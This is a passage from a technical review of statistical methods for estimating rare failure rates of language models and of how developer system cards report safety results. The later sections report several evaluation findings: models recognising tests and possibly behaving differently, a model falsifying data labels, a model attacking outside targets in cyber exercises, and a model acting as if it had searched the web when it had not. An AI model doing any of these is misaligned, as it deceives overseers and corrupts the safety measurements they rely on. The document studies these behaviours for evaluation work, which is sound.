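When the true rate is 10⁻⁴, an estimate of 10⁻² raises the expected log loss by about 0.0095 nats compared with predicting the true rate, and an estimate of 10⁻⁶ raises it by 0.00036 nats. The increase from the hundredfold overestimate is 26 times the increase from the hundredfold underestimate, and under the Brier score it is 10,000 times as large.

The log score penalises errors more heavily when fewer responses are needed to detect them. If a prompt's true failure rate is 10⁻⁴, about 300 responses give strong evidence against an estimate of 10⁻², but equally strong evidence against 10⁻⁶ takes more than 8,000. For safety, the importance of an error depends on the harm it could lead to, and an underestimate may be more harmful even though it is harder to detect. In a small test, an underestimate can even score better than the true rate. The same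 prompt has a 90% chance of producing no failures in 1,000 responses, in which case 10⁻⁶ scores better than 10⁻⁴.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* argues for a measure that lets the evaluator choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. Its Shifted-Power Bregman loss is

integral from p to q of (t − p)/(t + c)ᵃ dt,

where p is the true probability and q the estimate. The integral adds up the distance from the true value at every probability t between p and q, with more weight on values near zero. A larger exponent a penalises underestimates more. At a = 1.5, estimates that are too high and too low by the same factor cost about the same. The small constant c keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. Before averaging over events, the paper multiplies each loss by p^(a−2), so that a tenfold error counts about equally at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.

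The table compares the measures at a true rate of 10⁻⁴, with c set to 10⁻⁸. Only values in the same row are comparable.

| Measure | Estimate of 10⁻² | Estimate of 10⁻⁶ | Estimate of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio error, powers of ten | 2 | 2 | Infinite |
| Log score, expected penalty | 0.0095 | 0.00036 | Infinite |
| Brier score, expected penalty | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Shifted-power loss, a = 1.5 | 16 | 16 | 196 |
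| Shifted-power loss, a = 2 | 3.6 | 93 | 9,991 |

The paper suggests a = 1.5 for neutral comparisons between methods, 1.7 to 2.2 for product safety, and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. For these audits, it also recommends giving extra weight to the rarest events.

The choice of *a* can determine which method has the lower loss. On the paper's four-layer model, splitting had an average loss of 27.6 at *a* = 1.5, compared with 47.0 for recombination. At *a* = 2, splitting had a loss of 4,547, while recombination, which tends to overestimate, had a loss of 857. Evaluators should therefore fix *a* before they see the results. They still need reference probabilities to calculate the loss, so using it doesn't make a rate of 10⁻⁵ any easier to check.

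### Coverage on average and for a single prompt

Pooled intervals can contain the true failure probability for 95% of prompts and still miss it for many of the prompts with high failure probabilities. In the earlier example with a Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior and 20 responses, the 95% upper limit was 1.95% after no failures and 10.4% after one. If the prior is correct, 95% of all prompts have failure probabilities below their limits.

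The limit is never below 1.95%, so it is never too low for a prompt with a failure probability under 1.95%. All the errors therefore fall on the riskiest 13% of prompts, where coverage averages only about 60%. A prompt that fails 2% of the time produces no failures in 67% of sample sets and then gets a limit that is too low, so its coverage is 33%. For a prompt that fails 5% of the time, coverage is 64%.

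*Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2020) defines average coverage over a whole set of fixed values, so individual values can have less than 95% coverage. Hoff (2022), in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals*, shows how far one group's coverage can differ from the average when measurements are normally distributed. If the groups' true means vary as much as the measurement noise, his formula gives 99.4% coverage for a group at the overall mean. Coverage falls to 41% for a group three standard deviations from the mean, and to 11% for a group four away. Hoff notes that the outlying groups, such as counties with high levels of radon, are often the ones that matter most.

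The same thing happens when the model uses known features. *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas* (2018) finds coverage above the stated level for areas close to their predicted values and much lower coverage for areas far from them. *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates* (2023) reports both the average coverage and the lowest coverage of any subgroup. In some of its finer groupings, the lowest coverage was well below the stated level, which the paper describes as a tradeoff for shorter intervals.

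Hoff describes intervals that use data from other groups but keep exactly 95% coverage for each group. The other groups' data affect only how the interval splits its 5% error rate between the two sides. In data on 916 homes in 82 Minnesota counties, these intervals were narrower than standard ones in 77 counties, and the standard intervals were 30% wider on average.

Pooling data across prompts can't lower the upper bound for a prompt with no failures in 20 responses and still guarantee 95% coverage for each prompt. A prompt with a failure probability below 13.9% has more than a 5% chance of giving 20 safe responses in a row. A method that ruled out such a probability after 20 safe responses would therefore have less than 95% coverage for prompts with that probability.

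To test coverage where it matters most, the evaluator can draw a few hundred fresh responses to every prompt. With 300 responses, a prompt that fails 1.95% of the time has a 99.7% chance of producing at least one failure. The evaluator can then take larger samples from the prompts that produced a failure and report coverage separately for different ranges of the reference rate.

High coverage alone is easy to achieve, since an interval from 0 to 100% always contains the true value. Kawano and colleagues therefore also report an interval score, where lower is better. For 95% intervals, it adds the width to 40 times the distance by which the interval misses the true value. For rare failures, this score has the same weakness as the Brier score. Suppose the true rate is 10⁻⁴ and 20 responses contain no failures. An interval from 0 to 10⁻⁶ misses the true rate but scores 0.004, while the exact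 two-sided interval from 0 to 16.8% contains it and scores 0.168. The falsely reassuring interval therefore scores better by a factor of 42.

### Validation without a reference

Often there is no reference, and the evaluator must compare methods on the same sample that produced the estimates. Cross-validation divides the sample into parts, fits each method on all but one part, and compares its estimates with the failure frequencies in the part left out. Those frequencies are noisy too, so even a perfect estimate appears to have a large error.

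Kawano and colleagues correct for this noise in two steps. They first use the differences between the parts to estimate the error from dividing the sample, and subtract it. They then correct for the error that all the parts share because they come from the same sample. Without the second correction, the score would favour methods that follow the observed frequencies too closely.

The test of the score used the chatbot ratings described earlier, with about 108 labels in each of 63 categories. Every procedure had the same total number of labels and chose among seven estimators. The table gives averages over 100 samples.

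| Validation procedure | True error of the chosen estimator, in points | Reported error as a multiple of the true error |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected cross-validation | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| Ordinary cross-validation | 1.53 | 4.00 |
| Separate test sample, 50% of labels | 1.56 | 2.59 |
| Separate test sample, 20% of labels | 1.68 | 3.54 |

Ordinary cross-validation selected equally good estimators, but the corrected score also estimates how large their error is. That estimate can still be off in a single sample. In the paper's worked example, it was 1.09 points for an estimator whose error over repeated samples was 1.53.

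Data thinning tests a model using only each group's estimate and its sampling variance. In *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation*, Kawano, Parker and Li (2026) use random noise of the right size to split each estimate into two independent ones, then fit the model to the first and test it on the second. If an estimate has a standard error of 2 percentage points and 60% of the information goes to fitting, the estimate used for fitting has a standard error of about 2.6 points and the one used for testing has about 3.2.

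The paper recommends using between 50% and 70% of the data for fitting, because a smaller share makes the test favour simpler models and a larger share makes the test estimates too noisy. For prompts, favouring simpler models could mean choosing ones that pull the estimates for exceptional prompts too far towards the average.

Thinning requires normally distributed estimates with known variances, so it is poorly suited to rare failures. A prompt with no failures has an estimated variance of zero, so thinning adds no noise and both estimates it produces are zero. An evaluator who has the individual responses can instead split them into two random groups, which avoids the normal approximation. But if neither group contains a failure, the test can't distinguish a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ from one of 10⁻⁶. Cross-validation has the same limitation, and it measures average error over categories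 rather than calibration for single prompts.

### Conflicting results on importance sampling

Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matches the reference with 10 to 20 times fewer responses than plain sampling. In the tests of Logit Path Extrapolation, importance sampling did worse than extrapolation, which needed up to 30 times fewer responses than plain sampling. The two studies differ in almost every way that could affect the result.

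| | Angell and colleagues | Logit Path Extrapolation tests |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 | Qwen 3 4B |
| Requests compared | StrongREJECT requests with a failure in the reference | HarmBench requests with no failure in 100 responses |
| Reference | 10,000 responses per request | 100,000 responses per request |
| Proposal model | Tuned, with token mixing and early switching | Complete responses from a variant with refusal removed |
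| Main measure | Log-ratio error | AUROC |

The most likely reason importance sampling did poorly in the second study is that its proposal was not tuned, so a few large weights may have determined how the requests ranked.

The measures also test different things. In the Logit Path Extrapolation tests, plain sampling gave every request without a reference failure a score of zero. Its AUROC was therefore (1 + s)/2, where s is the average chance that it finds a failure for each of the other requests. If those requests fail once in 10,000 tries and the budget is 1,000 responses each, s is 9.5% and the AUROC is 0.55, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Extrapolation can score much higher by ranking the requests for which plain sampling finds no failures, even if its probabilities are badly wrong. Angell and colleagues' measure tests the size of the probabilities, but the saving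 it shows depends partly on the minimum of 10⁻⁶ they assigned to zeros.

The saving a study reports also depends on how often the tested prompts fail. If a prompt fails 3% of the time, 1,000 plain responses contain about 30 failures and give a relative standard error of about 18%. Liu and colleagues note that methods based on a proposal model typically need an additional procedure to find an effective one, and for such a prompt the extra work may not be worthwhile.

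To compare tuned importance sampling with extrapolation for rare failures, researchers would need to run both on the same model and requests, with reference probabilities each estimated from at least 100,000 responses. They should report log-ratio errors as well as rankings, and count the computation needed to tune the proposal and to run two models at every token.

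## Stating uncertainty in safety claims

If an evaluator samples 20 model responses to each of 300 prompts and finds no failures among the 6,000, the result supports four different 95% upper bounds, depending on what the claim is about.

| What the claim is about | 95% upper bound | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Average over these 300 prompts | 0.05% | 1 − 0.05^(1/6,000) |
| Average over the population they were randomly drawn from | 0.99% | 1 − 0.05^(1/300) |
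| One prompt named in advance | 13.9% | 1 − 0.05^(1/20) |
| All 300 prompts at once | 35.3% | 1 − (0.05/300)^(1/20) |

### Where the four bounds come from

If all 300 prompts had the same failure probability p, the probability of seeing no failures in 6,000 responses would be (1 − p)^6,000, which falls to 5% at p = 0.05%. If the probabilities differ but have the same average, a run with no failures is even less likely, so the bound holds however the risk is spread across the prompts. Such a run therefore supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that these 300 prompts produce failures in at most 0.05% of responses when sent equally often under the same settings. The bound does not apply to other prompts.

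A claim about the population needs a random draw of prompts, and it has to allow for the worst case, in which some prompts always fail and the rest never do. In that case, twenty responses to a prompt are no more informative than one. If the population average is m, a randomly drawn prompt produces no failures with probability at most 1 − m, and all 300 do so with probability at most (1 − m)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% at m = 0.99%, which is therefore the 95% upper confidence bound on m. Drawing more prompts lowers this bound, but drawing more responses per prompt doesn't. The same 6,000 responses, spread over 6,000 randomly drawn prompts, would have given a bound of 0.05% for the population too. If the evaluator wrote the prompts by hand or took them from a benchmark, the results give no population bound for user traffic.

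The 13.9% bound for one prompt is the counting bound for 20 safe responses. The evaluator must name the prompt before seeing the results.

The last bound applies when an evaluator wants to state a limit for every clean prompt and have all the limits be correct. Suppose all 300 prompts failed 14% of the time. About 15 of them would still produce 20 safe responses, and the evaluator would wrongly report that each fails less than 13.9% of the time. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% error allowance by the number of prompts. Each prompt then gets an allowance of 1 in 6,000, and the bound rises to 35.3%. Lowering the bound to 1% for all 300 prompts takes 866 clean responses per prompt, compared with 299 for a single prompt.

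There is one exception, for an evaluator who commits in advance to making a joint claim only if all 6,000 responses are safe. If they are, the evaluator can claim that none of the 300 prompts fails more than 13.9% of the time, because if any did, the whole run would be free of failures less than 5% of the time. A single failure on any prompt rules out this joint claim. In a large evaluation, some prompts usually do fail, and the 35.3% bound still holds for the prompts with no failures.

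All four bounds apply only to failures that the judge would flag. If the judge detects at least 80% of failures on every prompt, dividing the bounds by 0.8 gives upper bounds for all failures of 0.06%, 1.2%, 17.4% and 44.1%. Partial pooling can't help here without outside data, because a run with no failures contains no information about how failures cluster.

### What a clean result is worth as evidence

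An upper bound shows which failure rates a result excludes. Kaur's comparison of two candidate rates, used earlier for a single prompt, shows how far a result should shift belief between a higher rate p and a lower one half as large. A clean run of n independent trials multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ,

and a run with exactly one failure multiplies them by about twice that. The table applies these formulas to 520 trials, the size of AdvBench.

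| Higher rate | Lower rate | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Favours the lower rate 13.7 to 1 | Favours the lower rate 6.8 to 1 |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | Favours the lower rate 3.7 to 1 | Favours the lower rate 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | Favours the lower rate 1.3 to 1 | Favours the higher rate 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | Favours the lower rate 1.03 to 1 | Favours the higher rate 1.9 to 1 |

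A clean run and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about ln(2)/n, or 0.13% for 520 trials. The clean run is stronger evidence above that rate and weaker below it. Kaur presents this as a correction to critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless. The comparison is a little odd at the top of the table, where the higher rate exceeds about 0.27%. There, a single failure in 520 trials also favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would have produced more failures.

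The numbers also depend on using a lower rate half as large for comparison. If the alternative is instead a model that never fails, 520 samples without a failure favour it over a rate of 0.1% by only 1.7 to 1, but a single failure rules it out.

The strength of evidence needed depends on the stakes. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The evidence must then favour the lower rate by 100 to 1. Kaur's formula gives the number of clean trials needed as 915 when the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

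Kaur compared the sizes of eight evaluation suites with these requirements. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5% when the true failure rate is 1%. At a true rate of 0.1%, a run would show no failures 59% of the time with AdvBench and 73% of the time with the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT. Comparing two models takes more prompts. If one fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 15% with the smallest suite (250 prompts) to 59% with the largest (2,100). Reaching an 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

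This audit used only the number of prompts and assumed failure rates, and didn't test the suites themselves. Two of the eight don't measure harmful answers: one consists of multiple-choice questions, and Kaur uses another for its 250 safe prompts, which test for unnecessary refusals. These details don't change the conclusion that suites of this size can support claims about failure rates near 1% but not near 0.01%.

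The same reasoning applies to red teams, who adapt their attacks as they go. A campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones provides 9-to-1 evidence of safety when it fails once. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that at a rate of 0.1%. If the campaign succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure provides only 1.5-to-1 evidence. Evaluators therefore need to know how often the attack works on known unsafe and known acceptable models. They must also count a hundred linked attempts by one expert as one trial.

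### Repeated responses are not independent trials

Kaur's formulas assume independent trials, which is reasonable for a claim about one fixed prompt. In a claim about a population of prompts, however, repeated responses to the same prompt are partly redundant, as in the category averages earlier.

The clean run of 300 prompts with 20 responses each shows how much this can matter. The table compares population averages of 0.1% and 0.05%. Low concentration, as defined in the section on partial pooling, means that failures come from few prompts.

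| How failures are spread over prompts | Evidence for the lower average |
|---|---|
| Every prompt has the same failure probability | 20 to 1 |
| Beta distribution, concentration 10 | 5.5 to 1 |
| Beta distribution, concentration 2 | 2.2 to 1 |
| Each prompt always fails or never fails | 1.2 to 1 |

The evaluator has the same 6,000 safe responses in every row. Treating them as 6,000 independent trials gives 20 to 1, even if the correct figure is close to 1 to 1.

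Kaur gives the standard survey correction for this problem, which divides the number of responses by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of responses per prompt and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. For a beta distribution, ρ is 1/(concentration + 1). With a concentration of 10, the 6,000 responses count as 2,200 and the evidence comes to 3 to 1, weaker than the correct 5.5 to 1. Kaur warns that the correction is approximate and prefers the beta-binomial model, which produced the two middle rows. After a clean run, both methods need a concentration from earlier data.

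In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) tested whether a fault detector would wrongly flag healthy components as faulty. They simulated about 3.5 million episodes, but only 20 different components had enough data. They therefore report no false positives among 20 components, with an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-positive rate. The detector passed because this bound was below the 20% tolerance they had set beforehand. They state that this result doesn't mean the detector has no false positives, and that the bound doesn't extend to kinds of component they didn't test.

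### What developers publish

Developers release most major models with a system card, a document that describes the model's safety tests. The table shows how several results from 2026 were reported.

| Result | Counts | Stated uncertainty | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, simulated coding tasks | 34 flags in 54,218 tasks | None beside the counts | Severity 3 or more on a five-level scale |
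| OpenAI, workplace tests | Percentages only | None in the table | Unintended outcomes in seven named categories |
| Apollo Research, in OpenAI's card | 17 of 10,000 runs | None beside the counts | Falsified data labels |
| Anthropic, harmful requests | Percentages only | A ± figure, not defined in the table | A response that facilitates the requested harm |

The first three rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Readers can calculate an interval themselves where the card gives counts. GPT-6 Astra had 34 flags in 54,218 tasks, a rate of 0.063% with a 95% interval of about 0.043% to 0.088%. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had 73 flags on the same tasks. Neither model received a flag at severity 4, the highest level, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of such flags is 0.0055%. This bound applies to flags, which a model assigns after reading the agent's reasoning.

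The workplace table includes several rates of 0.0%, including for destructive actions. Without the number of runs, a reader can't tell whether the upper bound is 3% or 0.03%. The card does report 95% intervals for its fixed set of jailbreak prompts. It also warns that a zero rate in one test, where the model could have attacked a planted decoy, doesn't show that the model would respect every boundary elsewhere. OpenAI expanded its discussion of this limitation six days after publishing the card.

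Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. It reports that 94.67% (± 0.73%) of responses to harmful requests were harmless when sent through the API with no system prompt. The tables don't show whether the ± figure is a standard error or a 95% margin. One child-safety result is 99.90% (± 0.15%). That range extends above 100%, so the ± figures probably come from the normal approximation, which works badly for rare failures.

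Results of exactly 100% have no ± figure, even though a sample with no failures only puts an upper bound on the failure rate. In multi-turn child-safety conversations, the model responded appropriately 84% of the time (± 6%) without a system prompt and 100% of the time on claude.ai. If the conversations were independent, the 6-point margin implies about 140 conversations if it is a 95% margin, or about 37 if it is a standard error. If the claude.ai test used the same number, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 2% with 140 conversations or 8% with 37. Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Opus 5 also reports its perfect child-safety scores without a ± figure.

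Earlier documents had the same gaps. In a preliminary review of nine developer documents, from the GPT-4 report of 2023 to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. It was in the Claude 2 model card, which reported four bad cases among 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. The figure therefore shows how many prompts can fail but not how often a user would see a failure.

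### OpenAI's deployment simulation

System cards usually measure failures on deliberately difficult prompts, and OpenAI says in its card that the resulting error rates don't represent ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast the rates users would encounter. They took de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. A grader model labelled the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader labelled real conversations to check the forecast. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the company has started using the method before releases.

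The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For disallowed content, it was right in 12 of 13 such cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

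The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of this error came from differences between the simulation and the real product. The researchers estimate that without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. A confidence interval calculated from the simulated responses covers only sampling noise, so it would have left out the main source of error.

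Williams and colleagues also state what their search for new kinds of misbehaviour could have missed. They assumed the search would find any new type that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 real responses, and that there were at most ten new types. As in the bound for all 300 prompts, they divided the 5% error allowance, giving 0.5% to each of the ten types. A type that occurs in at least 0.00286% of responses has at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The search found no new type, so on these assumptions, they can say with 95% confidence that any new type occurs in less than 0.00286% of responses.

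This claim is unusually explicit, so a reader can question each part of it. The weakest part is the assumption that the search finds everything that occurs ten times, because the evidence for it is one fairly common behaviour that the search would have caught in an earlier release. The threshold is also high for a popular product, since a behaviour at that rate would occur about 71,500 times in 2.5 billion responses. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million, and suggest importance sampling as an extension.

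They registered their predictions and scoring rule in advance and disclose how later changes affected the result. The p-value for the comparison with difficult prompts was 0.13 for the forecasts made before release. It fell to 0.006 after they improved the simulation, which they did before seeing the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected errors, and the p-value rose to 0.047. They therefore don't treat the final value as confirmation.

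### What no interval includes

A confidence interval doesn't cover a change in the prompts, the users, the settings or the test itself.

Settings alone can change a failure rate tenfold. In Anthropic's September card, 5.33% of Claude Fable 5.1's responses to harmful requests were harmful without a system prompt, compared with 0.47% on claude.ai with one. Changes to the test can also shift the rate. For the older Claude Fable 5 on claude.ai, the July card gives a harmless rate of 98.51% (± 0.14%) and the September card gives 99.54% (± 0.07%). The measured failure rate fell to less than a third for a model already on the market, and the change was many times larger than either margin. The September card attributes such differences to routine updates of the evaluation.

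Williams and colleagues found that, in a typical category, misbehaviour rates in real traffic varied more from week to week within one release than between consecutive releases, though updates to the system prompt may explain part of the weekly variation.

Test prompts can differ greatly from what users send. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as much as they resembled the queries. The comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of those. A test with no failures gives no upper bound on the failure rate in deployment unless the evaluator assumes something about how the test prompts and user prompts are related. Suppose the 300 prompts were a random sample of 98% of the traffic, and the other 2% were of a kind the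 test left out. The upper bound on the overall failure rate would then be 0.98 × 0.99% + 2%, or about 3%, with 2 percentage points coming from the untested kind of prompt.

Models can also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional evaluations as evaluations, and 5.4% of those from real use. If a model behaved safely whenever it recognised a test, and recognised the test in 98.9% of the 6,000 responses in the opening example, only about 66 responses would be informative. The upper bound on the average would then rise from 0.05% to about 4.4%. This is an extreme case, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on it.

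The rates from deployment simulation were much closer to those from real use, but they may not stay that close. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Leaving out the cases where either model showed awareness hardly changed the comparison, but a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. The 95% interval for Astra's 17 falsifications in 10,000 runs is about 0.10% to 0.27%, and Apollo's conclusion would be the same if the interval were ten times narrower.

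Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked outside targets in simulated cybersecurity exercises. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The model often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the test would overstate the risk.

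Because of these gaps, developers need an argument that connects a test result to the decision to release a system, such as a safety case, which attaches evidence to each claim. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes that every piece of evidence should state the exact configuration tested, an expiry date and what the evidence depends on. Changing the system prompt then invalidates only the evidence that depends on the prompt. The paper also separates the probability of a failure from the probability that the failure causes harm, which depends on safeguards outside the model. A low failure probability therefore supports only part of the argument, and harm can also occur without any failure. The paper illustrates the scheme with an invented customer-refund agent, and nobody has yet tested whether the scheme improves decisions.

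### A reporting form

Kaur proposes a 22-entry form for reporting red-team tests that find no failures. The entries include the exact counts, what counts as one trial and the strongest claim the result permits, but not the judge's error rates or the prior or proposal model behind an estimate. The shorter form below includes these and works for any of the methods described earlier. Its three examples are invented but use numbers from earlier sections.

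| Entry | Frequency estimate | Pooled estimate | Importance-sampling estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Failure probability of one prompt: 0.10% | Failure probability of one prompt: 0.33% | Failure probability of one prompt: 0.010% |
| Prompts and selection | Named before sampling | One of 1,000 prompts on a topic, all reported | Named before sampling |
| Responses per prompt | 10,000, with 10 failures | 20, with no failures | 400 from the altered model, with 200 failures; 100 from the original, with none |
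| Settings | Model version, system prompt, temperature 1.0, test dates | The same | The same, with weights calculated at temperature 1.0 |
| Judge error | People confirmed all 10 flags and found no misses in 1,000 unflagged responses | People confirmed all flags; the judge detects 80% of failures | People confirmed all 200 flags; no check for misses |
| Method | Failures divided by responses | Beta-binomial model | Weighted average of failures |
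| Prior or proposal | None | Beta(0.1, 9.9), fitted to the 1,000 prompts | Model altered to refuse less, mixed with 20% original responses |
| Interval | 95% Clopper–Pearson: 0.05% to 0.18% | 95% posterior upper limit: 1.95% | 95% normal interval: 0.009% to 0.011% |
| Sensitivity | Upper bound of 0.55% if missed failures are included | 2.4% if missed failures are included; 0.21% with a Beta(0.02, 1.98) prior; 13.9% without pooling | Upper bound of 2.95% from the 100 original responses alone |

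In the first column, the check of 1,000 unflagged responses can't rule out that the judge missed more failures than it found. If the evaluator allows a 2.5% chance of error for each upper limit, the limits are 0.18% for flagged failures and 0.37% for missed ones, or 0.55% in total. A developer who needs to claim a rate below 0.2% should spend the next hours checking more unflagged responses, because sampling more responses from the model would barely lower the total.

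The 1.95% limit in the second column has only average coverage (see the section on calibration), so it is mainly useful for deciding which prompts to test further. A public claim that this particular prompt fails less than 2% of the time would require about 150 failure-free responses to the prompt itself.

The third column has by far the narrowest interval and is the easiest to misread. Its numbers come from the earlier example in which the altered model rarely produces the main kind of failure, and the estimate is ten times too low. Only the sensitivity entry in that column indicates that the estimate could be too low, so the claim should read "about 0.01% for the kinds of failure that the altered model produces, and below 2.95% for all kinds".
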